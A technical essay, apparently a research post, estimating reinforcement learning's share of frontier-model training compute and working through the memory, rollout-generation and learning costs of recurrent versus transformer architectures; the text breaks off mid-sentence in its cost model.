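Anthropic has disclosed some information about its total training compute, but not the share that went to reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that McCandlish later clarified that this includes reinforcement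 learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

The statement matters because many estimates of reinforcement learning's share start from a guess about pretraining. Nesov had guessed that the first training run for the Claude Opus 4 series took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and now thinks it took fewer. When the estimate for pretraining falls, the same amount of reinforcement learning becomes a larger share. If Anthropic used as much compute on reinforcement learning for one of these models as Cursor used on its part of Composer 2.5, reinforcement learning would account for more than a third of the operations. There is no direct evidence that it did, but a company of Anthropic's size could easily afford it.

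Final training runs are also a small part of what developers spend. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs accounted for about 10% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its rival MiniMax. Most of the rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. On H800 chips at $2 per chip-hour and 10% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $560 million, less than 6% of that quarter's spending.

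A developer choosing an architecture would also have to pay for experiments with it, and reinforcement learning's share of those experiments could be quite different from its share of the final run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers tell the public how they allocate compute. If they reported the hours of compute used in each training phase, those figures would be far better evidence than any of the estimates above.

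### What more reinforcement learning buys

Whether the share keeps rising depends largely on the returns. Loss, the usual measure of pretraining, is no help, since Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. A comparison with an index of capabilities is more informative. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists figures from Anthropic for four OpenAI models:

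| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 gained 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in pretraining loss, while GPT-4.5, which had much better pretraining, gained 10. This difference helps explain why developers moved compute to reinforcement learning. But o1 and o3 also write long chains of thought, so some of the gain comes from extra compute that users pay for every time they run the model.

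In *How well does RL scale*, Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI, argues that reinforcement learning scales surprisingly poorly and that most of the gain comes from longer reasoning, which reinforcement learning mainly enables models to use well. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published of o1's scores on a mathematics competition. Letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half as steep, so matching the first gain would take twice as many factors of ten, or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

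Epoch AI replies that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that the slopes are based on a handful of points. It also cites a comparison in which a better training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Because reinforcement learning still used little compute relative to pretraining, OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 10,000, but they don't show that the returns are high.

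The ScaleRL study by Khatri and colleagues (2025) models performance as an S-shaped function of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, B is how steeply the score rises, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. If this is right, more compute on the same recipe eventually stops helping. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that the curve flattens only after very long training, so shorter runs can't locate the ceiling reliably.

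Shen and colleagues studied how to divide a budget between the two phases. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and used reinforcement learning to train them on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they fitted

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the compute for reinforcement learning and C₀ a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in C adds the same number of points, g. Pretraining therefore helps twice: it raises the score at any given C, and it makes further reinforcement learning more productive, because g grows with T.

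Under this law, the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget, from about 20% of operations when the best model has 50 million parameters to 28% when it has 680 million. At a utilisation ratio of three, those shares are 43% and 54% of the hours. But the largest budget was 10²¹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of Anthropic's 10²⁶, and chess puzzles are a narrow task. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same dependence on pretraining, but that experiment did not establish the best split. The best split also depends on how success is measured. When a model had 16 attempts at each puzzle and any success counted, extra pretraining often helped more than extra reinforcement learning.

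### What could stop the rise

If every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds the same number of points, each gain takes more compute than the last. When reinforcement learning is 1% of training compute, a tenfold increase adds 9% to the total. When it is 50%, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Reinforcement learning compute could grow rapidly in 2024 and 2025 because it started so low. A company that already uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining can't repeat that growth without a much larger budget or cuts to pretraining.

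Cuts to pretraining look unlikely. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI's gains came from post-training alone for 18 months, but that the company has since fixed its problems with pretraining. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor found a lower pretraining loss led to better results after reinforcement learning, which agrees with the chess experiments. *Composer 2.5* announces that Cursor is now training a significantly larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute. If the total for Composer 2.5 was 4 × 10²⁵ operations, Cursor could increase its further training fivefold and that training's share of compute would still drop from 85% to about 43%.

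Good tasks may also run short. A model learns from problems that it solves only some of the time, and it uses these up as it improves. Chen and colleagues describe one run where the tasks were slightly too hard, and the number of problems that no rollout solved jumped after the first update. Sandboxes can be a bottleneck as well. In another of their runs, engineers tried 960 rollouts at once, and some sandboxes took an hour to start. The engineers cut the number to 96, which made generation inefficient. On the other hand, Epoch AI notes that much of the effort since o3 has gone into extending reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code, and each new domain brings tasks on which a model can still make early gains with little compute.

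Safety policy could increase the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. According to oaoage, one of Anthropic's objections is that a limit on loss would shift development towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

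### A range for today and for 2028

For the strongest general-purpose models at the end of 2026, a reasonable estimate is that reinforcement learning takes 15–50% of training operations, with 30% as a central guess. The low end is somewhat above DeepSeek's minimum for V3.2 a year earlier, and the high end is the equal split that xAI implied for Grok 4. The range excludes Composer's 85% because its base model was small and the figure includes continued pretraining. At a utilisation ratio of three, the range becomes 35–75% of accelerator-hours, with a centre of about 55%.

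Reinforcement learning seems likely to use 20–65% of training operations by the end of 2028, with a central estimate of 40%. Larger budgets and new domains should raise the share, but pretraining's share is unlikely to collapse, given the renewed work on it. Measured in hours of computing time, reinforcement learning's share is roughly 45–85%, with a central estimate of about two thirds. Even at 85%, switching to a design that pretrains a hundred times more slowly would make training take about 16 times as many hours.

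## Work out the cost of generating rollouts

If reinforcement learning already takes about 55% of training hours, a recurrent design could make up for slower pretraining by generating rollouts in much less time than a transformer. The time saved would depend on why generation is slow and how much of each training cycle it takes.

### What one token costs

To write a token, a chip multiplies the model's weights with a few vectors, but first it has to fetch the weights from memory. It also has to fetch the KV cache of the rollout it is continuing. Suppose the weights take up W bytes, the chip works on B rollouts side by side, each rollout is L tokens long so far, and the cache takes k bytes per token. One step reads W + B × L × k bytes and produces B tokens, so the traffic for each token is

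bytes per token ≈ W/B + L × k

Dividing by the memory bandwidth gives the time. *EfficientRollout* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this formula to predict how long a generation step will take on a given machine.

All the rollouts use the same weights, so one read serves the whole batch and the first term shrinks as B grows. Each rollout has its own cache, so the second term doesn't change with B. Schreiber, in an analysis of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B for the company Aleph Alpha, also treats the time to read the weights as fixed and shared across the batch, with a variable time added for the cache. In *Inference Arithmetic*, a worked example on a personal site, the hardware reads 69 GB of weights and 16 GB of caches at 6.7 terabytes per second, so each generation step takes 12.75 milliseconds. Processing a 1,024-token prompt on the same hardware takes 36.6 milliseconds, about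 as long as three generation steps, because one pass handles the whole prompt.

Past a certain batch size, arithmetic becomes the limit. Each token needs about two operations per parameter, and at 16 bits each parameter is two bytes, so the arithmetic takes as long as fetching the weights when

B = operations per second / bytes per second

Nvidia's H800 performs 989.5 trillion operations and reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so adding rollouts beyond 295 no longer reduces the chip time per token. This threshold is much higher for a mixture of experts, because a large batch makes the chips read nearly all the experts while each token uses only a few. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token, which raises the threshold about thirtyfold, to roughly 9,000 rollouts.

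### A rollout of 131,072 tokens

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and each stores keys and values for 8 heads of width 128. With two bytes per number, one token's cache takes up

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing* gives 20 GiB for this model at 64K tokens, which matches. At 131,072 tokens the cache is about 43 GB. That is already an economical design, since groups of query heads share their keys and values. If each of the model's 64 query heads had its own, the cache would be 344 GB.

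DeepSeek-V3 further compresses what it stores for each token, to 576 numbers in each of 61 layers. That comes to about 70,000 bytes per token, or 9.2 GB for the same rollout.

A linear-recurrence layer stores a matrix for each head instead. With 60 layers, each with 32 heads of 128 by 128, the whole state takes about 63 MB at the hundredth token and at the millionth. Hybrid models fall between the two. *TreeWY* (Ghantasala, 2026) gives figures for Qwen3.5-397B, whose 45 linear layers hold a state of 90 MiB while its 15 attention layers add 30 KiB per token. At 131,072 tokens, these together take 4.1 GB, 98% of it for the attention layers.

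Eight H800s have 640 GB of memory and a combined bandwidth of 26.8 terabytes per second. A dense model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB, which leaves 500 GB. The table shows how the batch size changes when this model uses each kind of memory, assuming that every rollout is at full length.

| Memory of earlier tokens | Size per rollout | Rollouts that fit | Tokens per second, all rollouts together |
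|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cache | 43 GB | 11 | 480 |
| Compressed cache | 9.2 GB | 54 | 2,300 |
| Hybrid like Qwen3.5-397B | 4.1 GB | 121 | 5,100 |
| Linear-recurrent state alone | 63 MB | 7,900 | 57,000, limited by arithmetic |

These figures are upper limits, because real systems need working memory and never reach peak speed. The differences depend heavily on length. At 8,192 tokens, 186 rollouts with the ordinary cache would fit in memory and together produce about 7,800 tokens per second, so the advantage of pure recurrence falls from more than a hundredfold to about sevenfold. A compressed cache would come within roughly a factor of two of the arithmetic limit.

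Measurements on small models support this. Badger ran a linear-time recurrent design with 170 times as many simultaneous sequences as similarly capable transformers, and got 12 times the throughput. Throughput should rise less than the number of sequences once arithmetic limits speed. But the two designs ran on different inference software, and the models answered fewer than 2% of grade-school maths questions correctly in one attempt, so we can't infer how much a frontier model would gain.

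Only designs that replace the growing KV cache get these savings. Looped transformers don't get them, and neither do the newer token-to-token designs that keep a KV cache. The savings are therefore mostly a reason to use linear recurrence, which adds little hidden reasoning.

### How a training cycle divides its time

Several groups have timed the parts of a cycle. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2026) covers three models at the Chinese company Moonshot. *History Doesn't Repeat Itself but Rollouts Rhyme* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 32-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics and code. Kim and colleagues used three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on eight older A100 chips. All three groups studied synchronous training, in which the learning step waits for the whole batch of rollouts. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers an agentic case, in which Qwen3-8B was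 trained to repair software on 32 H800 chips.

| Study | Task or model | Longest rollout, in tokens | Rollouts | Learning | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Moonlight, 32 H800s | 65,536 | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-72B, 128 H800s | 40,960 | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| Qin and colleagues | Kimi K2, 256 H800s | 98,304 | 87% | 10% | 3% |
| He and colleagues | Mathematics | 16K | 91% | 7% | 2% |
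| He and colleagues | Code | 16K | 84% | 9% | 7% |
| Kim and colleagues | Mathematics, three models | 8K | 57–68% | Not separated | Not separated |
| Gao and colleagues | Software repair with tools | 32K | 54% generation, 15% starting environments | 23% | 8% |

Much of the variation comes from length. When He and colleagues allowed 32K tokens or more, rollouts took over 95% of the time. In *Libra* (2026), raising the sequence length from 1K to 32K tokens increased rollout time from 30 to 2,850 seconds and training time from 135 to 527 seconds, so the rollout share rose from 18% to 84%. Rollouts also lengthen as models learn. In one run by He and colleagues, the average response grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps.

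These shares include time when chips sit idle. In one of He and colleagues' synchronous training runs, the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. One rollout phase for Qwen2-VL-72B took about 70 minutes, and only a few very long rollouts were still running for nearly half of that time. At the start of the same phase, the caches didn't fit in memory, so the system had to evict some rollouts and recompute their caches later. A fixed-size state would prevent the evictions but would do little to reduce the idle time at the end.

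Agentic tasks add delays unrelated to the model. Gao and colleagues' cycle took 366 seconds on average when everything worked and 513 when environments timed out, which happened in about one in ten cycles in their production runs. In those cycles, starting the environments took 78% of the rollout time. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the main delay depends on the kind of sandbox. In lightweight containers, most of the time goes to setup and the agent's actions, while more strongly isolated environments take longer to start. This helps explain why generation can take 54% of a cycle for an 8-billion-parameter model repairing software in one system, while *PEARL* reports 82% for rollouts as a whole in another.

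A reasonable middle figure is that 70% of reinforcement learning's hours go on generation. Suppose a new design generates five times as fast, pretrains s times as slowly, and takes the same time for everything else. With reinforcement learning at 55% of a transformer's training hours, the new total relative to the transformer's is

0.45s + 0.55 × (0.3 + 0.7/5)

This is below 1 only if s is less than about 1.7. If reinforcement learning's share rises to two thirds, the limit on s rises to 2.1. Even if generation took no time at all, the limits would be only 1.9 and 2.4. Faster rollouts can therefore make up for slightly slower pretraining, but not for pretraining that is ten times slower. A design with much slower pretraining would be worthwhile only if it produced better models. For linear recurrence, where s is close to 1, the same fivefold gain would cut total training time by about 30%.

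### Long rollouts and the calendar

More chips can run more rollouts, but they can't make a single rollout arbitrarily fast, because each token depends on the one before. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of personal notes on the economics of running models, calculates that a Rubin, Nvidia's current accelerator, needs about 15 milliseconds to read its entire memory. A chip whose memory is full of weights and caches therefore takes about that long per step. According to the same notes, the read time has stayed around 20 milliseconds over many generations of memory, because capacity has grown along with bandwidth.

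At 15 milliseconds per token, 131,072 tokens take 33 minutes. If every learning step waits for one rollout of that length, a run of 1,000 steps takes at least 23 days, however many chips it uses. Rollouts of a million tokens raise that minimum to 174 days. In practice, the slowest rollouts can take even longer. Chen and colleagues describe a run with a limit of 128K tokens in which one rollout took 7,500 seconds, or more than two hours, including its tool calls. In agentic rollouts that *Heddle* (2026) profiled, the slowest took over four times as long as the median.

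A smaller memory of earlier tokens hardly helps when one long rollout is left running by itself. On the eight H800s in the example, generating each token requires reading 140 GB of weights and, with the ordinary cache, another 43 GB. Replacing that cache with a 63 MB state cuts the time per token from 6.8 to 5.2 milliseconds. Replacing the compressed cache instead saves only 6%. In rollouts of up to 8K tokens, Kim and colleagues found that multiplying by the weights took around 90% of the time in the final phase, while attention took less than 10%.

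Recurrence could also shorten the wait if hidden reasoning let a model solve the same task in fewer tokens. Halving the number of steps would halve the 33 minutes. That depends on the claim that a wide hidden channel improves reasoning, which we can't test by calculating memory traffic.

### What the hardware favours

A developer can make a transformer's rollouts cheaper by buying chips with more bandwidth relative to their arithmetic. Nvidia's H20 can do 15% as much arithmetic per second as the H800, but it has more bandwidth, at 4 terabytes per second, and costs about a third as much. Its threshold is 37 rollouts, compared with 295 for the H800. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. On a mathematics task with long answers, the H20s took 49–79% as long as the H800s.

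Rubin has 2.74 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's previous system, GB300, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), while Nvidia claims 1.6 to 5 times the arithmetic speed. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second and an arithmetic speed of 50 quadrillion operations per second for running models in a 4-bit format. With 4-bit weights, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 570 rollouts at once, nearly twice the H800's figure. Long rollouts with large caches will rarely reach that number, so bandwidth still limits generation on the new hardware, and developers still have a reason to want compact memory.

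Nvidia's new system also includes the Groq 3 chip. Tom's Hardware describes it as one of three chips, each suited to a different phase of the work. Groq built its earlier chips for fast generation by keeping the weights in on-chip memory, which is much faster than the memory beside a GPU but holds far less. Such memory would speed up generation for any architecture, but it might help recurrent models more, because a 63 MB state fits in it easily, while a 43 GB cache has to be spread over many chips or kept elsewhere.

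Agentic work also involves a lot of reading. In Gao and colleagues' tests, software-repair tasks take 30–50 turns, and at each turn the model has to process new text from its tools. In a game with 20–100 turns, most of the work was reading, and the two H800s finished in as little as 53% of the time the six H20s took.

This weakens the claim that reinforcement learning forces every architecture to work one token at a time. A transformer can read a 10,000-token tool result in one pass, which takes well under a second at the speed in *Inference Arithmetic*. A model with token-to-token latent recurrence would have to process the tokens one at a time, which would take about 150 seconds at 15 milliseconds per token. Danieli and colleagues' method, which solves for all the hidden states at once, might avoid this for networks with the right structure. But *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize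 Sequential Computation* (2026), a thesis on such methods, notes that the first versions scaled poorly as the state grew, and a model that passes its whole top layer forward has a large state.

### Cheaper attention

Developers can make rollouts cheaper without giving up attention. In the example above, compressing the cache from 43 GB to 9.2 GB raised throughput almost fivefold. Storing each cached number in 8 bits instead of 16 would halve the compressed cache, but could make the model less accurate.

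Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache the model reads, but not how much it stores. The model first picks the earlier tokens that seem relevant, using a score that takes little compute, then reads only their keys and values. If it picks 2,048 tokens out of 131,072, it reads 0.14 GB of compressed cache per new token instead of 9.2 GB. The full cache must still be stored, so the eight H800s can still hold only 54 rollouts, and fetching the weights now takes most of the time. Throughput would rise from about 2,300 tokens per second to at most 9,800, before accounting for the time spent on scoring. That is higher than the hybrid's figure in the table, though a hybrid could make its remaining attention layers sparse too.

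With context compaction, the model periodically replaces its earlier transcript with a summary. If it writes a 4,096-token summary whenever the context reaches 32,768 tokens, the largest cache is a quarter of what it would be after 131,072 tokens without compaction, so four times as many rollouts fit in memory. The average context falls from about 65,000 tokens to 18,000. Like a recurrent state, the summary has a limited size and can lose details the model later needs, but people can still read it.

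Together these methods can recover most of what a hybrid saves, and developers can use them without changing how they pretrain across positions. At very long contexts, though, these methods still use more memory than a purely recurrent model. If agents routinely worked with contexts of several million tokens, even the compressed cache would take up hundreds of gigabytes per rollout, and developers would have a much stronger reason to adopt linear recurrence.

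### Asynchronous training

Asynchronous training runs the generator and trainer at the same time, so learning doesn't have to wait for the slowest rollout. If a rollout can span up to 16 updates, the limit in two of the runs Chen and colleagues describe, the minimum time for 1,000 steps falls from 23 days to about a day and a half.

Changes to scheduling also help. *Part II: ROLL Flash* (2025) reports that letting each environment proceed at its own pace cut training on software tasks from 10.2 hours to 8.3, even with synchronous updates. Gao and colleagues ran each stage on separate hardware and trained asynchronously, which made training 1.31 to 2.05 times as fast as with several existing systems. Qin and colleagues kept training synchronous and used one early rollout from each group to predict which tasks would take long, then started those first. This and related changes shortened the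 slow final phase by 72–94%.

Asynchronous training eases the limit on training time, but the developer still pays to generate every token, so cheaper generation is still valuable. In the first of Chen and colleagues' runs, the generator used three times as many GPUs as the trainer, and the trainer still waited 30% of the time. In another run, it waited 74% of the time.

Updating the weights in the middle of a rollout raises another problem for hidden states. Fully asynchronous systems recompute the KV cache of unfinished rollouts with the new weights, as He and colleagues explain. A transformer can do this in one parallel pass. A model with token-to-token latent recurrence would have to replay 100,000 tokens in order, which takes 25 minutes at 15 milliseconds per token. Otherwise, it would have to continue from a hidden state that the old weights produced. Nobody seems to have measured how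 much this stale state would harm learning.

### Speculative decoding

The remaining remedy makes generation itself less serial. A cheap drafter proposes the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass, as if they were known text. It keeps the tokens up to the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. With the right acceptance rule, the output follows the same probabilities as ordinary generation. If the model accepts each drafted token with probability α and the drafter proposes γ of them, a pass yields on average

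(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. For α = 0.8 and γ = 3, that is about 2.95.

Speculative decoding uses computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle while the chip fetches weights, so it helps most with small batches. Each round of rollouts starts with a large batch, and checking drafts at that stage can slow generation down. Drafts are most useful near the end, when only a few long rollouts are left. Kim and colleagues therefore leave speculation off for the first 6–11% of decoding steps. Their drafter is a copy of the model with 4-bit weights, remade at each training step to match the updated model. In their main tests, this approach cut rollout time by 11–24% and the time for the whole training cycle by 7–16%.

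In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), Iso, Mitra and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small drafter for an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 chips. Generation became 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast, and whole cycles became 1.35 to 1.41 times as fast. The speedup was only 1.24 times when training was asynchronous. When the model already wrote long reasoning, drafting five tokens instead of three made generation slower than with no drafts.

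Results conflict on whether copying drafts from earlier text speeds up generation. Iso and colleagues found that a simple version roughly halved the speed of generation in one setting. Kim and colleagues found no gain from reusing old rollouts, and only 4–50% of tokens could be reused in their tests. By contrast, He and colleagues got a speedup and report that 75–95% of tokens could be reused from the previous rollouts on the same task. Qin and colleagues drew on other rollouts in the same group, which raised the average number of tokens per pass from 1.70 to 2.53. Copying probably works when rollouts are long and repetitive and the software checks drafts with little overhead. It is reasonable to expect speculation in general to make generation about 1.5 times as fast, with a larger gain for the rollouts that finish last.

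### Whether speculation survives recurrence

A transformer gets this speedup because it can check several positions at once. If a recurrent design had to give up the speedup, it would start out about 1.5 times slower at generating rollouts, the task that is supposed to favour it.

A model with linear recurrence can still check drafted tokens in parallel, but rejected tokens are harder to undo. A transformer drops their cache entries, whereas a recurrent state has already absorbed them and they can't be removed. The usual fix is to save a copy of the state at each drafted position. Ghantasala calculates that with three drafts, this raises Qwen3.5-397B's state from 90 to 360 MiB per rollout. Ghantasala's method computes all the outputs together and reconstructs only the state after the last accepted token. It reduced peak cache use by two to three times. It raised throughput by up to 1.49 times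 when memory was short and lowered it by a few percent otherwise. *ReplaySSM* (2026) stores the inputs to the state instead, so undoing a draft only requires moving a pointer. Engineers have therefore largely solved the problem for linear recurrence.

Looped transformers can also use speculation. In *WaveFront Decoding* (2026), the model drafts tokens with only some of its loops, so it needs no separate drafter. It keeps the half-finished vectors and then runs the remaining loops on all the drafts together.

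In some nonlinear recurrent models, each layer passes its state only to the same layer at the next token, as in many classic recurrent networks. A chip could then fetch a layer's weights from memory once and process the drafted tokens in order before moving to the next layer. The tokens would still be processed one at a time, but the slow fetch from memory wouldn't be repeated for each one. *Libtt* (2026), software for Tenstorrent's chips, already does this for recurrent layers. It processes several drafted tokens in one call, keeps the state on the chip, and saves a copy after each token. The same method should work for nonlinear layers whose recurrent weights fit on the chip.

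The approach fails when the top layer's state feeds into the bottom layer at the next token. To check the second drafted token, the model needs the top-layer state from the first, so it has to run the whole stack and fetch all the weights again. Exact checking then takes one full pass per drafted token, which is no faster than ordinary generation.

Huang, Ma and Liu (2026), in *Feedback Shortcut*, recover most of the speed by approximation. They train a small network to predict the top-layer states that the drafted tokens would produce, and the model uses these predictions to check all the drafts. In the next pass, the model recomputes those drafts with the better states it now has while it checks new ones.

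| Model size | Transformer's speedup from speculation | Speedup with top-layer feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 2.49 times | 2.36 times |
| 780 million parameters | 2.93 times | 2.75 times |

The approximation barely reduced prediction quality, and the models kept their advantage over ordinary transformers. These speedups are for generating one text at a time. With 256 at once, the corrected version was only about 1.7 times as fast as exact generation and fell further behind the transformer. Without the correction, the model matched the transformer's speed but lost 15–20% of the benefit of feedback.

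In reinforcement learning, small errors can add up over a long rollout. Huang, Ma and Liu used a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions and found a difference from exact generation of less than 0.0006 nats per token on texts of 1,024 tokens. If that rate held for 131,072 tokens, the total could reach 79 nats, enough for a whole rollout to have a very different probability than under exact generation. This is probably manageable, because a second correction reduces the difference about twentyfold and trainers already cope with rollouts from outdated weights.

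A bigger doubt is whether the method would work for the models the forecast is about. Huang, Ma and Liu trained theirs with an approximation that comes close to its final answer after two or three passes, which suggests that most of the useful feedback travels only a few tokens. A small network can guess such states fairly well. A model that did long reasoning in its hidden states would carry information that would be hard to predict from the drafted words or with a small network, and one round of correction would fix only the most recent step. The speedup is therefore likely to shrink as models do more of their reasoning in hidden states.

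## Work out the cost of learning from rollouts

Generating rollouts takes up most of a reinforcement learning cycle, but the trainer still has to update the model on them. With a transformer, the trainer can compute gradients for all positions of a rollout at once. It can't do this for a model with token-to-token latent recurrence, because it has the rollout's tokens but not the hidden states that the current weights would produce.

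### Replaying a finished rollout

Suppose "The ferry leaves at noon" is part of a successful rollout, and the trainer wants to make each of its words more likely. In a recurrent model, the probability of "noon" depends on the hidden state after "at", which depends on the state after "leaves", and so on. The trainer has to replay the words in order to get these states. It then works backwards from the last word:

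δₜ₋₁ = Jₜᵀδₜ + eₜ₋₁

Here δₜ is the effect of the hidden state hₜ on the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Jₜ is the matrix of derivatives of hₜ with respect to hₜ₋₁, and eₜ₋₁ is the direct effect of hₜ₋₁ on the loss through the next word. Engineers call this backpropagation through time.

The trainer can't simply skip the backward chain. After a success, it can raise the probability of a written token without working out how the token helped. This doesn't work for a hidden state, which has no probability to raise because it isn't chosen at random as a token is. If something in the state after "ferry" made "noon" more likely, only a gradient passed back through "at" and "leaves" can show how to strengthen it.

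With 70 billion parameters, as in the generation example, a transformer needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations to learn from one rollout of 131,072 tokens, and more than half of them are for attention. Eight H800s at 30% utilisation would take 52 seconds, if we ignore the memory that gradients and the optimiser take up. A recurrent model of the same size with an ordinary KV cache would have to fetch 140 GB of weights and an average of 21 GB of cache at every token, which takes 6 milliseconds. One forward and one backward pass through the rollout would therefore take 26 minutes, 30 times as long as the transformer.

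Asynchronous training can overlap this work with generation, but each learning step still starts from the weights produced by the previous step. At 26 minutes per step, 1,000 steps take 18 days, even if each rollout runs on its own eight chips.

### Memory and truncated backpropagation

The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Suppose the trainer stores only the input to each layer and recomputes the rest. With 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and two bytes per number, the stored inputs take up 1.3 MB per token and 172 GB for the whole rollout, four times the size of the KV cache.

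A transformer needs these results too, but it can learn from one rollout, free the memory and move on to the next. One long rollout already gives the chips 131,072 positions to work on at once. A recurrent model gives them only one position per rollout at a time, so it must hold many rollouts in memory at once to use the chips well.

Recomputing the missing results does not have to be slow. In the design by Oncescu and colleagues, the recurrence stays within each layer, and each layer's outputs are the stored inputs of the next. Once the trainer has these inputs, it can recompute the rest for all positions in parallel. It can also move most of the gradient calculations out of the serial loop, leaving only the gradients for the stored keys and values to compute in order.

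Truncated backpropagation saves more memory by stopping the backward pass after a fixed number of tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the stored layer inputs in the example shrink from 172 GB to 1.3 GB. The forward replay still has to cover the whole rollout, though, and the model can no longer learn long chains of hidden reasoning. If it stores a fact in its state at token 1,000 and uses it at token 50,000, no gradient through the state connects the two. Truncation does little harm when a state's influence fades quickly, but a model with such short-lived states isn't doing the long hidden reasoning that is supposed to justify switching to a recurrent model.

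### Why stored states go stale

The generator already computed every hidden state when it wrote the rollout, so the trainer could save them and skip the forward replay. A top-layer vector of 8,192 numbers takes 16 KB, or 2.1 GB for the whole rollout. With these states, the trainer could process every position in parallel, but it would still need the backward chain to teach the model what to put in them.

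The saved states are exact only until the next update. Unfinished rollouts in asynchronous training have the same problem. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, who trained recurrent networks to play games, called it recurrent state staleness in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) notes that a stored state gets less accurate as training goes on.

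One remedy is a burn-in period. *Acme* (2020), which describes DeepMind's software for reinforcement learning, explains that the network first runs through the start of a stored sequence without learning from it, to bring the state up to date. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) describes another remedy, recomputing the hidden states before each pass over the data, but this requires the forward replay again.

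Training can work well even with imperfect states. Kapturowski and colleagues' agent quadrupled the previous best score on a set of 57 Atari games. But a burn-in can only restore what the model can work out from a short stretch of text, so it wouldn't recover a plan that the model formed 100,000 tokens earlier and never wrote down.

Huang and colleagues found a related mismatch in a language model. They approximate the hidden states with parallel passes in training, so the trainer calculates slightly wrong probabilities for the words in a rollout. Starting the approximation from the states saved during the rollout helped. On grade-school maths problems, the share solved in one attempt rose from 12% to 14%, and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41% to 50%. An ordinary transformer solved 7% and 38%. So an approximation that takes little compute can work on short problems,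 where the chain of hidden states is also short.

The exact alternative is to recompute everything after every update. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes this for a model whose 48 encoder layers can process known text in parallel, while its 48 decoder layers must process it in order. During learning, the trainer replays the full history under the current weights and sends gradients through every path. Zhang acknowledges that the design's efficiency and its performance in large-scale reinforcement learning have yet to be established.

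### A cost model

Recurrence can change three parts of the training bill. Let p, c and s be the factors by which it multiplies the cost of pretraining, generation and learning, compared with a transformer. Reinforcement learning takes a share r of the transformer's training hours (called q in the earlier formula), and generation and learning take shares g and u of that. The recurrent model's cost relative to the transformer's is then

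(1 − r)·p + r·(g·c + u·s)

This illustration uses g = 0.75, u = 0.25, p = 5, c = 0.5 and s = 5. The split between g and u is close to the timings of real runs if everything except generation counts as learning, but the other three values are only meant to show how the formula behaves.

| Reinforcement learning's share of hours | Recurrent from the start (p = 5) | Recurrence added after pretraining (p = 1) |
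|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.31 | 1.31 |
| 55%, the central estimate for today | 3.14 | 1.34 |
| 90% | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| 100% | 1.63 | 1.63 |

With p = 5, the cost falls as reinforcement learning takes over, as the forecast predicts. But it never falls to 1. Even with no pretraining at all, the recurrent model costs 63% more, because the slower learning outweighs the cheaper generation. To break even at r = 1, it needs

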